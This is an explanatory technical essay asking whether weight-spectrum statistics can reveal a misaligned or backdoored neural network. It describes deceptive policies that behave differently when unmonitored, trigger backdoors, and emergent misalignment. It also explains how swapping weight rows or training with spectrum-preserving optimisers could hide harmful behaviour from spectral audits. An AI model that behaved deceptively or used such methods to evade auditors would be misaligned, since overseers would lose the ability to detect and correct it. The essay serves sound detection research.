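# Can weight statistics tell a misaligned neural network from a benign one?

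## Weight spectra and the question asked of them

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them over many rounds until the network's outputs fit the training data. The trained weights hold whatever the network has learned. People who download a finished model usually get the weights without the training data, which is one reason for interest in statistics that can be computed from the weights alone, without test data or running the model.

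Researchers developed most of these statistics to judge how good a model is. Safety researchers worry that a model may pursue goals its developers never intended, and it would be convenient if they could detect this with the same easily computed statistics. Whether they can depends on what a weight matrix is and how much of its information the statistics keep.

### What a weight matrix does

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, and each layer has at least one. A matrix W with N rows and M columns turns a vector x of M numbers into a vector Wx of N numbers, each a weighted sum of the inputs. The network usually applies a simple nonlinear function to Wx, then passes the result to later layers. In a language model, x encodes a piece of text in its context and often contains several thousand numbers.

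The singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into three factors, W = UΣVᵀ. The columns v₁, v₂, … of V are directions in the space of inputs, at right angles to one another, and the columns u₁, u₂, … of U are directions in the space of outputs. Σ holds the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, none of them negative. Multiplied out, the action of the matrix is

Wx = s₁(v₁·x)u₁ + s₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

So for each i, the matrix measures how much of the input lies along vᵢ, multiplies that amount by sᵢ, and outputs the result along uᵢ. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and its singular vectors lie along those two directions. In a layer, v₁ might respond to text that mentions a password and u₁ might push the model towards a refusal, though real directions are rarely so clear-cut.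 The value s₁ would then give the strength of that link, but the information about what is linked would be only in the vectors.

The spectrum is the set of singular values, without the singular vectors. Researchers often work with the matrix WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. In the small example, WᵀW has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) and eigenvalues 9 and 1. Dividing by the number of rows, N, makes matrices of different heights comparable, so a singular value s gives the eigenvalue λ = s²/N. A layer with 1,000 columns has 1,000 eigenvalues, which are usually plotted as a histogram with size on the horizontal axis and frequency on the vertical.

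Global weight statistics reduce the matrix further, to one number. The stable rank is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. It is 10/9, or about 1.1, in the example, and would be M for a matrix with M equal singular values. The matrix entropy measures how equal the squared singular values are. It is 1 when they are all equal and falls as a few become much larger than the rest.

### The spectrum of a random matrix

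To recognise a trace of learning in a histogram one needs to know how the histogram looks without any. The Marchenko–Pastur law supplies this. Fill an N × M matrix with independent random entries of mean zero and variance σ², and let both dimensions grow while the aspect ratio γ = M/N stays fixed at 1 or less. The histogram of the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N then settles onto the curve

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ)

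between two sharp edges, λ₋ = σ²(1 − √γ)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √γ)², and vanishes outside them. The individual entries do not matter, and neither does the exact distribution they come from, provided that very large entries are rare enough.

For a matrix with 4,000 rows, 1,000 columns and entries of variance 1, γ is 1/4 and √γ is 1/2, so the eigenvalues fill the interval from 0.25 to 2.25. The corresponding singular values of W run from roughly 32 to 95. At finite size the upper edge is blurred by an amount of order M^(−2/3), which is about 0.01 for 1,000 columns, so a largest eigenvalue of 2.26 would be unremarkable. A largest eigenvalue of 3 would be a spike, which is an eigenvalue clear of the random bulk, and would mean that the entries are not independent noise.

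### Heavy-tailed self-regularisation, 2018 to 2021

Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared the weight spectra of real networks with this law. Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting the noise in its training data. They argued that ordinary training regularises the weights by itself, and that the effect is visible in the spectrum.

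In a small image classifier, a 512 × 512 layer started with eigenvalues between 0 and about 3.2. After training, the bulk had much the same shape, but several eigenvalues now lay above it as spikes, the largest at about 7.2. The stable rank fell by roughly half, while the entropy fell only from about 0.92 to just under 0.91, so a single summary number can barely change even when the histogram clearly does. LeNet5, a 1990s handwritten-digit classifier that Martin and Mahoney retrained, also had a random-looking bulk, up to about 3.5, and spikes from about 5 to nearly 25. In the first large fully connected layer of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, the histogram instead had no visible edge and thinned out gradually to about 30, a slow decline called a heavy tail.

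Martin and Mahoney modelled each weight matrix as random noise plus a learned signal, and sorted the spectra into what they called 5+1 phases by how much the signal dominates. They then produced all of the phases in MiniAlexNet, a scaled-down AlexNet. They produced the five main ones by changing only the batch size, which is the number of training examples averaged in each weight update.

| Phase | Histogram of eigenvalues | What produced it in MiniAlexNet's first fully connected layer |
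|---|---|---|
| Random-like | Marchenko–Pastur curve with nothing outside it | Batch size 250 and above |
| Bleeding-out | A shelf of eigenvalues just past the upper edge | Batch size 100 |
| Bulk+spikes | Intact bulk, a few eigenvalues far above it | Batch size 32 |
| Bulk-decay | The edge blurs and mass leaks into a tail | Batch sizes between 32 and 2 |
| Heavy-tailed | No usable edge; the tail follows a power law | Batch size 2 |
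| Rank-collapse (the "+1") | Many eigenvalues at zero, one or a few very large | An extreme penalty on the size of the weights |

Test accuracy rose as batch size fell. Martin and Mahoney suggested that small batches let training extract fine correlations in the data that are lost when averaging over a large batch. That may well be right, but batch size changed both the accuracy and the spectrum, so the experiment cannot establish that the spectrum caused the change in accuracy.

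For a heavy-tailed spectrum the natural summary is the tail exponent α, defined by fitting ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α) to the largest eigenvalues. With α = 2, doubling λ cuts the density to a quarter; with α = 4, to a sixteenth. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail. The fitting procedure (the Clauset–Shalizi–Newman method) tries many starting points λ_min for the tail. For each it computes the likeliest exponent,

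α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min),

where the sum runs over the n eigenvalues above λ_min. It then measures the largest gap between the fitted and the actual cumulative distribution, and keeps the starting point with the smallest gap. AlexNet's three fully connected layers came out at 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02, and more than 80 per cent of the layers Martin and Mahoney examined in published image and language models lay between 2 and 4.

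The power-law fit is delicate. Martin and Mahoney trusted the estimator of α only from about 1.5 to 3.5. In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) treat any value above 6 as uninformative, and they show a layer of the image model VGG19 in which two different starting points for the tail fit almost equally well. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) report that power laws typically describe these spectra poorly. Martin and Hinrichs had answered an earlier objection of this sort by saying that the critics had probably not estimated α and the start of the tail jointly.

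The heavy tail in the spectrum comes from correlations among the weights, not from a heavy-tailed distribution of individual weights. When Martin and Mahoney randomly shuffled the entries of a layer in MiniAlexNet, keeping their values but destroying their arrangement, the spectrum returned to the Marchenko–Pastur curve.

The batch-size results led to the claim that made the theory known, that a smaller α goes with better generalisation, meaning better performance on data the network has not seen. In *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, Martin and Mahoney (2019) turned this claim into a score for a whole network, the average over layers of α times the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. They found that the score tracked published accuracies across more than 50 image models. According to *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson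 and colleagues, 2026), follow-up work in 2021 supported such averages for image models as long as the models compared were related.

Martin and Hinrichs have since derived α from the statistical mechanics of learning. They put the ideal layer at α = 2 and treat lower values as a possible sign of overfitting, so "smaller is better" holds only down to 2. Wilson and colleagues say that the metrics had lacked a rigorous statistical justification, and they offer one from Bayesian statistics. Mason-Williams and colleagues, however, deny that the metrics are dependably related to performance or training.

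### Whether a network learned, how well, and what

Much confusion about weight statistics comes from treating three questions as one: whether a network learned anything, how well it learned, and what it learned. Answering one does not answer the others, and the quality of the evidence differs for each.

The spectrum is most useful for showing whether anything was learned. Spikes or a heavy tail in a matrix that started out random are strong evidence that training put structure there. Their absence is weaker evidence that nothing was learned. As Martin and Mahoney point out, a good Marchenko–Pastur fit does not show that a matrix is random, because the signal may be too weak to change the histogram, and networks with random-like spectra can have fairly high test accuracy. The fitted exponent α is not a safe substitute for the whole histogram either. When Mason-Williams and colleagues drew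 10,000 random initialisations of a 512 × 512 layer, a small but non-negligible share had an α between 2 and 6, the range the theory associates with good training. This can happen because the fitting routine returns an exponent for whatever eigenvalues it is given, including those at the edge of a purely random bulk.

A network's weight spectrum can be a misleading guide to how well it learned. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares standard transformers with a variant in which a function that bounds the activations replaces a normalisation step. In one comparison, on 118 million training tokens, 92.2 per cent of the variant's layers had an α below 6, against 63.6 per cent for the standard model. By the theory's standard the variant was the healthier network, but its validation loss, the error on held-out text, was 27.9 per cent worse.

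Mason-Williams and colleagues used interventions to separate a layer's α from the network's accuracy. They trained 100 small digit classifiers to an average accuracy of 96.8 per cent, with every layer's average α between 2 and 6. They then either reset single layers to their values before training or replaced them with fresh random numbers. Many networks kept their accuracy after the reset, particularly when it was applied to a middle layer, while that layer's α moved far outside the range. This result is consistent with α correctly identifying an untrained layer whose training the network did not need, but it then follows that a layer's α cannot be used to infer the network's quality. Nor does this explain the networks that kept an α of around 5 after fresh random numbers had badly damaged them.

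The theory was not built to determine what a network has learned, which is the question that matters for safety. Its main appeal is universality. Martin and Hinrichs present α = 2 as a property of all well-trained networks, whatever their training data, architecture or training procedure. If that is correct, a network well trained to deceive and a network well trained to help should both have an α near 2, so α could not be used to tell them apart.

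The derivation by Wilson and colleagues has a similar limit, which enters at an identifiable step. Their measure of quality depends only on the eigenvalues of the final layer. At its best setting it equals, up to a constant, half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. The derivation initially includes a term that depends on the training targets, the answers the network was supposed to give. Wilson and colleagues drop this term, which is legitimate when the two models being compared had the same training data, because the term then cancels. It does not cancel when a clean model is compared with one trained on poisoned data, so the derivation does not justify using the formula for that comparison.

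### What would count as misaligned

A misaligned model has learned to pursue goals its developers did not intend. For example, a support assistant might learn to keep customers talking when its developers wanted it to solve the customers' problems.

A hidden objective is an unintended goal that ordinary use of the model does not reveal. For example, a coding assistant steers users towards one company's products and gives technical reasons when they ask why. A model with a deceptive policy behaves well when it expects scrutiny and differently when it does not, for instance by following the rules in a safety test but cheating on tasks it takes to be unmonitored. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a model writes sound code unless the request contains a particular phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. Emergent misalignment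 is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller dataset) on a narrow harmful task. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code starts to recommend violence in conversations unrelated to code.

Backdoors are the easiest of these to study because a researcher can plant hundreds of them and knows both the trigger and which models are clean. Nobody has comparable information about a deceptive policy that arose unplanned in training, and it is uncertain how far results on planted backdoors apply to such policies.

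### One model, a model and its base, many labelled models

What an auditor can learn from a statistic also depends on what it can be compared with. An auditor who has only one model can compare its weights only with a random matrix and with the range of values usual in other networks. Every competently trained model of any size differs from a random matrix, so that difference is no reason for suspicion. An unusual difference is not much stronger evidence, because it has too many innocent explanations. In MiniAlexNet, for example, changing the batch size alone moved a layer from one end of the main phases to the other.

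An auditor who also has the base model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned can subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights. The spectrum of the difference, ΔW, describes only the fine-tuning. The auditor often doesn't need to subtract, because the developer used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base matrix and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. The adapter is the product ΔW = BA of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and an adapter of rank 16, B and A together hold 131,072 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. Such an adapter has at most 16 non-zero singular values, so the Marchenko–Pastur curve for a full random matrix is the wrong comparison, and a power law fitted to 16 points would mean little. Work on adapters therefore has to rely on other features, such as the size of the change or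 its concentration in the leading direction.

Any fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and fine-tuning on a harmful dataset may change them more simply because it ran longer. A detector that seems to find misalignment may therefore only be detecting longer training. A fair test needs to compare the misaligned model with a benign one trained from the same base by the same recipe, with a weight change of the same size.

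A researcher can compute a set of statistics for each of several hundred adapters, labelled as poisoned or clean, and train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier learns which statistics to use, so the researcher needs no theory of why poisoned weights should look different. However, the unknown model must resemble the labelled ones, because the classifier may learn to recognise how that particular poisoned set was made.

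The usual measure for such detectors is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one. Suppose three poisoned adapters score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The poisoned adapter scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value below 0.5 means that good cases tend to score higher than bad ones.

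The AUROC does not depend on how rare bad cases are, so it is convenient for comparing detectors but a poor guide to how one will perform in deployment. A detector that flags every poisoned adapter and 1 per cent of clean ones has an AUROC of at least 0.99. But if one adapter in a thousand on a public repository is poisoned, the detector will flag about eleven adapters per thousand, and ten of them will be clean.

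## Why the same spectrum can belong to a safe and an unsafe network

The claim that α is universal is empirical and disputed, and it might not hold for some other spectral statistic. A more general limit follows from linear algebra and applies to every statistic computed from singular values alone, whether or not any theory of training is correct.

### Rotating a weight matrix

An orthogonal matrix is a square matrix R for which RᵀR = I, the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by R rotates or reflects it without changing its length. Permutation matrices, which only put the entries of a vector in a new order, are orthogonal too. Take a weight matrix W = UΣVᵀ and multiply it on each side by an orthogonal matrix of the right size, so that W′ = RWQ. Then

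W′ = R(UΣVᵀ)Q = (RU)Σ(QᵀV)ᵀ

R preserves lengths and angles, so the columns of RU are still unit vectors at right angles, and the same is true of QᵀV. The right-hand side is therefore a singular value decomposition of W′ with the original Σ. The singular values are unchanged, but the matrix now responds to different inputs and produces different outputs.

Conversely, if W = UΣVᵀ and W′ = U′ΣV′ᵀ have the same shape and the same singular values, then W′ = RWQ, where R = U′Uᵀ and Q = VV′ᵀ (taking U, V, U′ and V′ as full square matrices). So a spectrum determines a matrix only up to an arbitrary rotation of its inputs and another of its outputs.

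An n × n matrix has n² numbers, but its spectrum has only n. The other n² − n describe the singular vectors, half for U and half for V. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the spectrum keeps one number in 4,096, and a global statistic such as the stable rank or α keeps even less. All of these statistics are content-blind, meaning they can take the same value for networks that have learned different or even opposite things.

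### A network that refuses harm and its mirror image

The smallest useful example is a network with two inputs and two outputs. The input is (1, 0) for a harmful request and (0, 1) for a harmless one. The matrix W turns the input into a score for complying and a score for refusing, and the network takes the action with the higher score. Swapping the columns of W gives a second matrix, W′.

| Score | W, harmful request | W, harmless request | W′, harmful request | W′, harmless request |
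|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | −2 | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Refuse | 4 | −1 | −1 | 4 |

W refuses the harmful request by 4 to −2 and grants the harmless one by 3 to −1. W′ grants the harmful request and refuses the harmless one.

WᵀW has rows (20, −10) and (−10, 10), and its eigenvalues solve λ² − 30λ + 100 = 0. They are 26.18 and 3.82, so the singular values of W are 5.12 and 1.95. W′ᵀW′ has rows (10, −10) and (−10, 20), which lead to the same equation and the same singular values. W and W′ therefore both have a stable rank of 1.15. They also contain the same four entries, so statistics of the distribution of individual weights, such as the mean or the kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the outlying values are), are also identical.

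The two matrices differ in their singular vectors. The leading output vector is about (−0.64, 0.77) for both, which means "refuse rather than comply". The leading input vector is (0.85, −0.53) for W and (−0.53, 0.85) for W′. The strongest link therefore runs from harmful requests to refusal in W and from harmless requests to refusal in W′, and it is equally strong in both.

The trick also works on a deep network. A moderation model might have many layers and end in two outputs, "allow" and "block". If we swap the two rows of its final weight matrix, along with any final biases (constants added to the outputs), the new model allows whatever the old one blocked, and vice versa. The earlier layers are unchanged, and the last layer has the same spectrum and the same entries in a different order. A detector that combined the spectra of every layer would therefore give both models the same score.

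Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, prove the invariance for the gradient of an adapter, which describes how a batch of training data would change the adapter's weights. Their theorem covers any function of the gradient's singular values. They also tested whether two such functions, the effective rank and the sum of the singular values, could tell clean training data from data with shuffled labels, mismatched content or an altered format. On three language models, the AUROC stayed between 0.40 and 0.59. The theorem alone does not predict this result, because corrupting the data does more than rotate the gradient. Scores that used the gradient's direction reached 0.79 on the smallest model but only 0.58 and 0.67 on the others, and they mostly detected the change of format. The experiment therefore supports the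 claim that spectra miss the data's content more strongly than the claim that directions capture it.

### Learning with a frozen spectrum

Training can also change behaviour this much without changing the spectrum, if the method holds the singular values fixed. The row exchange example doesn't establish this, because nobody trains a misaligned model by exchanging rows.

Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small digit classifiers by updating chosen factors of W = UΣVᵀ and freezing the rest. Training only the singular vectors, with every singular value held at 1, gave a test accuracy of 95.5 per cent. The network went from guessing to reading digits fairly well, yet its spectrum did not change. Training only the singular values gave 37.2 per cent, and training everything gave 97.5 per cent. Training the singular values along with the vectors therefore helped a little, but the network could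 reach most of its accuracy without changing them.

Language models can also learn while the spectra of their weight matrices stay almost unchanged. In *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation*, Qiu, Buchholz and colleagues (2025) write each weight matrix as RW₀P, where W₀ is a fixed random matrix, and train only the orthogonal matrices R and P. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.70 on held-out text, compared with 14.73 for the standard optimiser, AdamW. (Lower perplexity means better prediction.) Apart from small numerical errors, its matrices kept the spectra of their random starting points. Comparing those spectra with the Marchenko–Pastur curve would therefore reveal almost nothing about the model's training on 50 billion tokens of text.

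Fine-tuning is closer to what an auditor would face. *Pion* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an optimiser that rotates the existing weights slightly on each side at every step. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of the language model Qwen3-1.7B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 4.06 to 25.42 per cent, slightly more than AdamW did, and kept the spectra almost exactly as they were. Ordinary training is not designed to preserve the spectrum in this way, although rotation of the singular vectors seems to account for much of ordinary post-training too. A developer who used such a method to train a deceptive policy would produce a model whose spectra matched those of the base model.

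### The spectrum of a weight change

Subtracting the base model would expose that developer. If W is the base matrix in the small example and W′ the fine-tuned one, the weight change ΔW = W′ − W has rows (5, −5) and (−5, 5), and its singular values are 10 and 0. W and W′ have identical spectra, but their difference lies in a single direction, with a singular value larger than any in either matrix. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that when the spectrum stays fixed, the size of ΔW measures how far the matrix has rotated.

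But suppose the base model is the harmful W′, and a safety team repairs it by fine-tuning it into W. The weight change is then −ΔW, with rows (−5, 5) and (5, −5). Its singular values are again 10 and 0, because changing the sign of a matrix never changes its singular values. The spectrum shows that the weight change was large and concentrated, but not whether it removed the safeguard or installed it.

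*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) provides an approximate example in real models. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting weight change from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. A random weight change had little effect. The weight change that teaches toxicity and the one that suppresses it have the same singular values, apart from any common scale factor.

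The two changes do not have exactly opposite effects on behaviour. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that on the larger Llama-2-7B, plain subtraction did not reduce toxicity effectively without harming other abilities, because the toxic weight change also contained components shared with unrelated tasks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions more generally that networks are highly nonlinear and that adding weight changes can have effects simple arithmetic does not predict. Neither point weakens the invariance argument, because the two changes have the same singular values however well the subtraction works.

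### One function with many spectra

Networks with exactly the same behaviour can also have different spectra. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For any c > 0, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, but can change the spectra of its weight matrices.

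For example, suppose we put two ReLU neurons in front of W. The first passes on the "harmful" signal and the second the "harmless" one, so the first weight matrix is the identity, with singular values 1 and 1. We then rescale the first neuron with c = 10.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First matrix, rows | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (10, 0), (0, 1) |
| Its singular values | 1, 1 | 10, 1 |
| Its stable rank | 2 | 1.01 |
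| Second matrix, rows | (−2, 3), (4, −1) | (−0.2, 3), (0.4, −1) |
| Its singular values | 5.12, 1.95 | 3.18, 0.31 |
| Its stable rank | 1.15 | 1.01 |

A harmful request now produces a hidden signal of 10 instead of 1, but the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase, so the scores are still −2 and 4. The model refuses the same requests as before, but the first matrix, whose spectrum was perfectly even, now has a dominant direction.

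Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used symmetries of this kind to challenge the idea that networks generalise well when the loss is flat around their trained weights. They showed that an equivalent network could be made arbitrarily sharp. Mason-Williams and colleagues apply the same strategy to weight statistics. Multiplying a whole layer by b and dividing the next by b can push every norm-based statistic they consider above or below any chosen value. The exponent α and the stable rank don't change, because their formulas use only ratios between eigenvalues. But scaling neurons by different factors changes those ratios and can therefore change both statistics, as the table shows for the stable rank.

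Rescaling is only one way to change a network's weights without changing its behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) lists several others, including adding a neuron with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing ones. Adding one with incoming weights (100, 0) to the small network would raise the largest singular value of the first matrix to just over 100 without changing the network's behaviour, so anyone could add a spike to a harmless model's spectrum this way.

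Rescaling the weights does not affect some measures. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) describes one, which estimates a network's complexity from how the loss behaves around the trained weights. Computing the loss requires data, so this measure lacks the main convenience of weight statistics. It also cannot show what the network has learned to do, because swapping the network's outputs together with the training labels leaves the loss, and hence the coefficient, unchanged.

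How much rescaling matters in practice depends on where the weights come from. Rescaling a neuron does not change the loss, so the loss has no slope in that direction. As a result, under gradient descent with very small steps, the squared length of a ReLU neuron's incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights stays constant. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) discusses how conserved quantities of this kind constrain training. For the first neuron in the example, the difference is 1 − 20 = −19 before the rescaling and 100 − 0.2 = 99.8 after it, so no such training run leads from one network to the other. Larger steps change the difference, and a penalty on weight size pulls it towards zero. Ordinary training therefore reaches only a small part of the possible versions of a network, but someone who edits the weights after training can choose any version without changing the loss.

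A statistic that could in principle take any value may still be informative about the networks people actually train, which is presumably why some researchers do not insist on invariance. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) treats invariance to rescaling as "a desirable property rather than a necessary criterion" for a measure of generalisation.

### From possible networks to likely ones

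The same reply is open to someone who hopes to detect misalignment from spectra. The invariance argument rules out reading a network's goals from its spectrum by logic alone. It does not rule out a correlation, because misaligned training might tend to leave larger, sharper or more concentrated changes than benign training does. The natural way to express this is a likelihood ratio. For a statistic with the observed value t,

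LR(t) = P(t | misaligned) / P(t | benign)

Observing a feature of the spectrum multiplies the odds that a model is misaligned by the ratio of how common the feature is in misaligned models to how common it is in benign ones. Suppose the leading direction holds most of the weight change in 30 per cent of misaligned models and 10 per cent of benign ones. Observing this triples the odds, but misalignment may still be unlikely if it is rare. If the feature is equally common in both groups, observing it does not change the odds.

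In some cases the ratio is exactly 1. One example compares the comply/refuse network, trained from random weights, with a second network trained the same way but with all the labels swapped. A random starting matrix is as likely as the same matrix with its rows swapped. Gradient descent from the swapped start, on the swapped labels, repeats the first run with the rows swapped at every step. Every run therefore has an equally likely mirror run that ends with the same spectrum but the opposite behaviour, so no spectral statistic can be evidence for one behaviour over the other.

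Similar results hold for general rotations of the input. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), rotating the inputs before training does not change the distribution of training trajectories for a network that starts from Gaussian random weights. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) proves that if a learning algorithm has no preferred directions and its data are suitably standardised, a linear transformation of the data only multiplies the learned weights by an orthogonal matrix, which leaves their spectrum unchanged.

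Fine-tuning breaks the symmetry because it starts from a base model that already has learned behaviors. If the base model refuses harmful requests, training it to comply has to reverse that behavior, while benign training in the same area may only reinforce it. In the small example, the reversal requires a change of size 10 and the reinforcement requires almost none. That would push the ratio for large changes above 1. But a benign customer may also want to reverse a behavior, for instance to change the model's answer format or stop it from refusing medical questions, and the ratio would then fall closer to 1 or all the way to it.

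Narrowness could have a similar effect. A backdoor that ties one trigger to one response might need only a few directions, whereas general instruction training probably needs many. But narrow benign training, which is the relevant comparison, might need just as few. A policy of behaving well except in special circumstances might also leave a trace, because exceptions are learned differently from rules. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) finds that image classifiers store wrongly labelled examples mainly in the intermediate singular values and the general rule in the largest. This shows that the kind of learning can affect a spectrum, but learning mislabelled images is very different from learning a deceptive policy.

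A likelihood ratio can also differ from 1 for reasons unrelated to misalignment. In one collection of naturally flawed training data, Gan and colleagues found that spectral statistics separated good examples from bad ones perfectly, but only because the statistics tracked response length. Training length could similarly confound a comparison of networks if the harmful ones were trained for longer, so the ratio should be estimated with the same training recipe on both sides: P(t | misaligned, recipe) / P(t | benign, recipe).

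*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) comes closest to rebutting content-blindness. Paul trained 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The benign ones came from supervised training on good answers. Most of the others came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, with the preference for harmless or for helpful answers reversed. A classifier separated the groups with an AUROC of 1.00 in every pairing, but it may have detected only the training method, which differed between the benign and harmful adapters. Comparing reversed harmlessness with reversed helpfulness is fairer because both used the same method and settings, but that test included only five adapters.

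The classifier also used the angles between an adapter's singular vectors and those of the benign adapters. These angles received about ten times the weight of features describing the spectrum's shape and thirty times the weight of those describing its size. Paul concludes that the spectrum's size reflects the amount of training but not its objective. In an earlier pilot, adapters trained for 600 steps had summary statistics within 4 per cent of the benign average when their behaviour had diverged most.

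One preliminary test does favour purely spectral features. The shape of the spectrum alone separated four adapters with reversed harmlessness from two with reversed helpfulness. The invariance argument permits such a correlation, but a random ordering of six adapters would separate them as cleanly one time in fifteen. The larger classifier, trained on DPO adapters, failed when Paul applied it to adapters built by inserting a behavioural direction straight into the weights. It scored all of them as more benign than any DPO adapter. Those adapters could not produce coherent text, so the reversal may be an artefact of a broken method. If it is not, the same geometric evidence can point towards misalignment or away from it, depending on how the model was made.

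## When random-matrix theory says a planted change is visible

A spike in a weight change can be evidence of misalignment only if misaligned training tends to produce one. Random-matrix theory gives an exact condition for a spike to appear in an idealised case, where the weight change is a few meaningful directions plus random noise.

### A signal in a noisy matrix

Suppose a layer has N rows and M columns, with N at least as large as M, and fine-tuning changes its weights by

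ΔW = E + βabᵀ

E is noise, with independent entries of mean zero and variance σ². The second term is the signal, a rank-one matrix with singular value β that maps inputs along b to outputs along a. Without the signal, the eigenvalues of ΔWᵀΔW/N would follow the Marchenko–Pastur curve, which ends at σ²(1 + √γ)², where γ = M/N. Whether the signal is visible depends on its strength relative to the noise, θ = β²/(Nσ²).

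As the matrix grows, the largest eigenvalue settles at

- σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ) if θ > √γ
- σ²(1 + √γ)² if θ ≤ √γ

So a signal stronger than √γ produces a spike, and a weaker one leaves the largest eigenvalue at the edge of the bulk. This abrupt change is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition. The leading eigenvector's overlap with b, measured as the squared cosine of the angle between them, converges to (1 − γ/θ²)/(1 + γ/θ) above the same threshold and to zero below it.

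The earlier matrix has 4,000 rows, 1,000 columns and noise of variance 1, so γ is 1/4, the bulk ends at 2.25 and the threshold is 0.5. A signal with β = 40 has θ = 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the largest eigenvalue stays at about 2.25 and the leading eigenvector is unrelated to b. A signal with β = 63.2 has θ = 1, which is above the threshold. It produces a spike at 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, and the overlap is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6, or an angle of about 39 degrees.

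Even the visible signal is weak. Its singular value of 63.2 lies well within the noise's range of 32 to 95, and it contributes about 0.1 per cent of the sum of squared entries. It can still produce a spike because some of the noise reinforces it. Along b, the squared length of the output divided by N is about 1 + θ = 2, below the maximum of 2.25 for pure noise. But it reaches 2.5 along a direction that combines b with noise that happens to line up with it. When θ is 0.4, no combination appreciably exceeds 2.25.

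The threshold matters only to an auditor who doesn't know b. An auditor who knew b could multiply ΔW by it and compare the length of the result with the length expected from noise. In the example, the length is 1, plus or minus about 0.02, with noise alone, and 1.4 with the signal that was invisible in the spectrum.

### Where the formulas come from

In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2008, first published in 2005), Baik, Ben Arous and Péché proved the transition for complex Gaussian data and conjectured that the threshold was the same for real data. In *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (2004), Baik and Silverstein proved the threshold and the spike's location for real and complex data that need not be Gaussian. Their proof requires only independent, identically distributed random variables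 with a finite fourth moment, which rules out very frequent extreme values.

The formula was also tested on simulated 2,000 × 1,000 matrices. For planted strengths of 2 and 3, it predicts spikes at 3.75 and 4.67. Matrices with Gaussian entries gave 3.78 and 4.59, and matrices with entries of +1 or −1 gave 3.76 and 4.67. Even at 200 × 100, every spike was within 0.2 of its predicted position. Layers of modern language models are larger than this, so if the theory fails on them, matrix size is unlikely to be the main reason.

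Both papers are about samples of data in which a few directions have unusual variance. Debashis Paul (2007), in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*, found the corresponding transition in the eigenvectors for Gaussian data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, analysed noise plus a low-rank matrix, which is the model of ΔW above, and obtained the same threshold. They also gave a separate overlap for each side of the matrix. In the example with θ = 1, the overlap is 0.6 for the input direction but only 0.375 for the output direction, so the leading singular vectors would give a better estimate of which inputs the change responds to than of how it affects the output.

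Two conditions in the proof matter for real weight changes. The rank of the signal must stay fixed as the matrix grows, so the formulas suit a signal with a handful of directions better than one with several hundred. The signal must also have no special orientation relative to the noise. In fine-tuning, the same gradient steps produce both signal and noise, so the second condition is an approximation that may or may not be good.

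Their theory also covers noise with other spectra. The threshold then depends on how the density of the noise spectrum falls near its edge, and it is positive if the density falls to zero as a power of the distance to the edge. A threshold can therefore still exist when the bulk is not a Marchenko–Pastur curve, but the value √γ and the simple formulas no longer apply.

### The same signal spread over more directions

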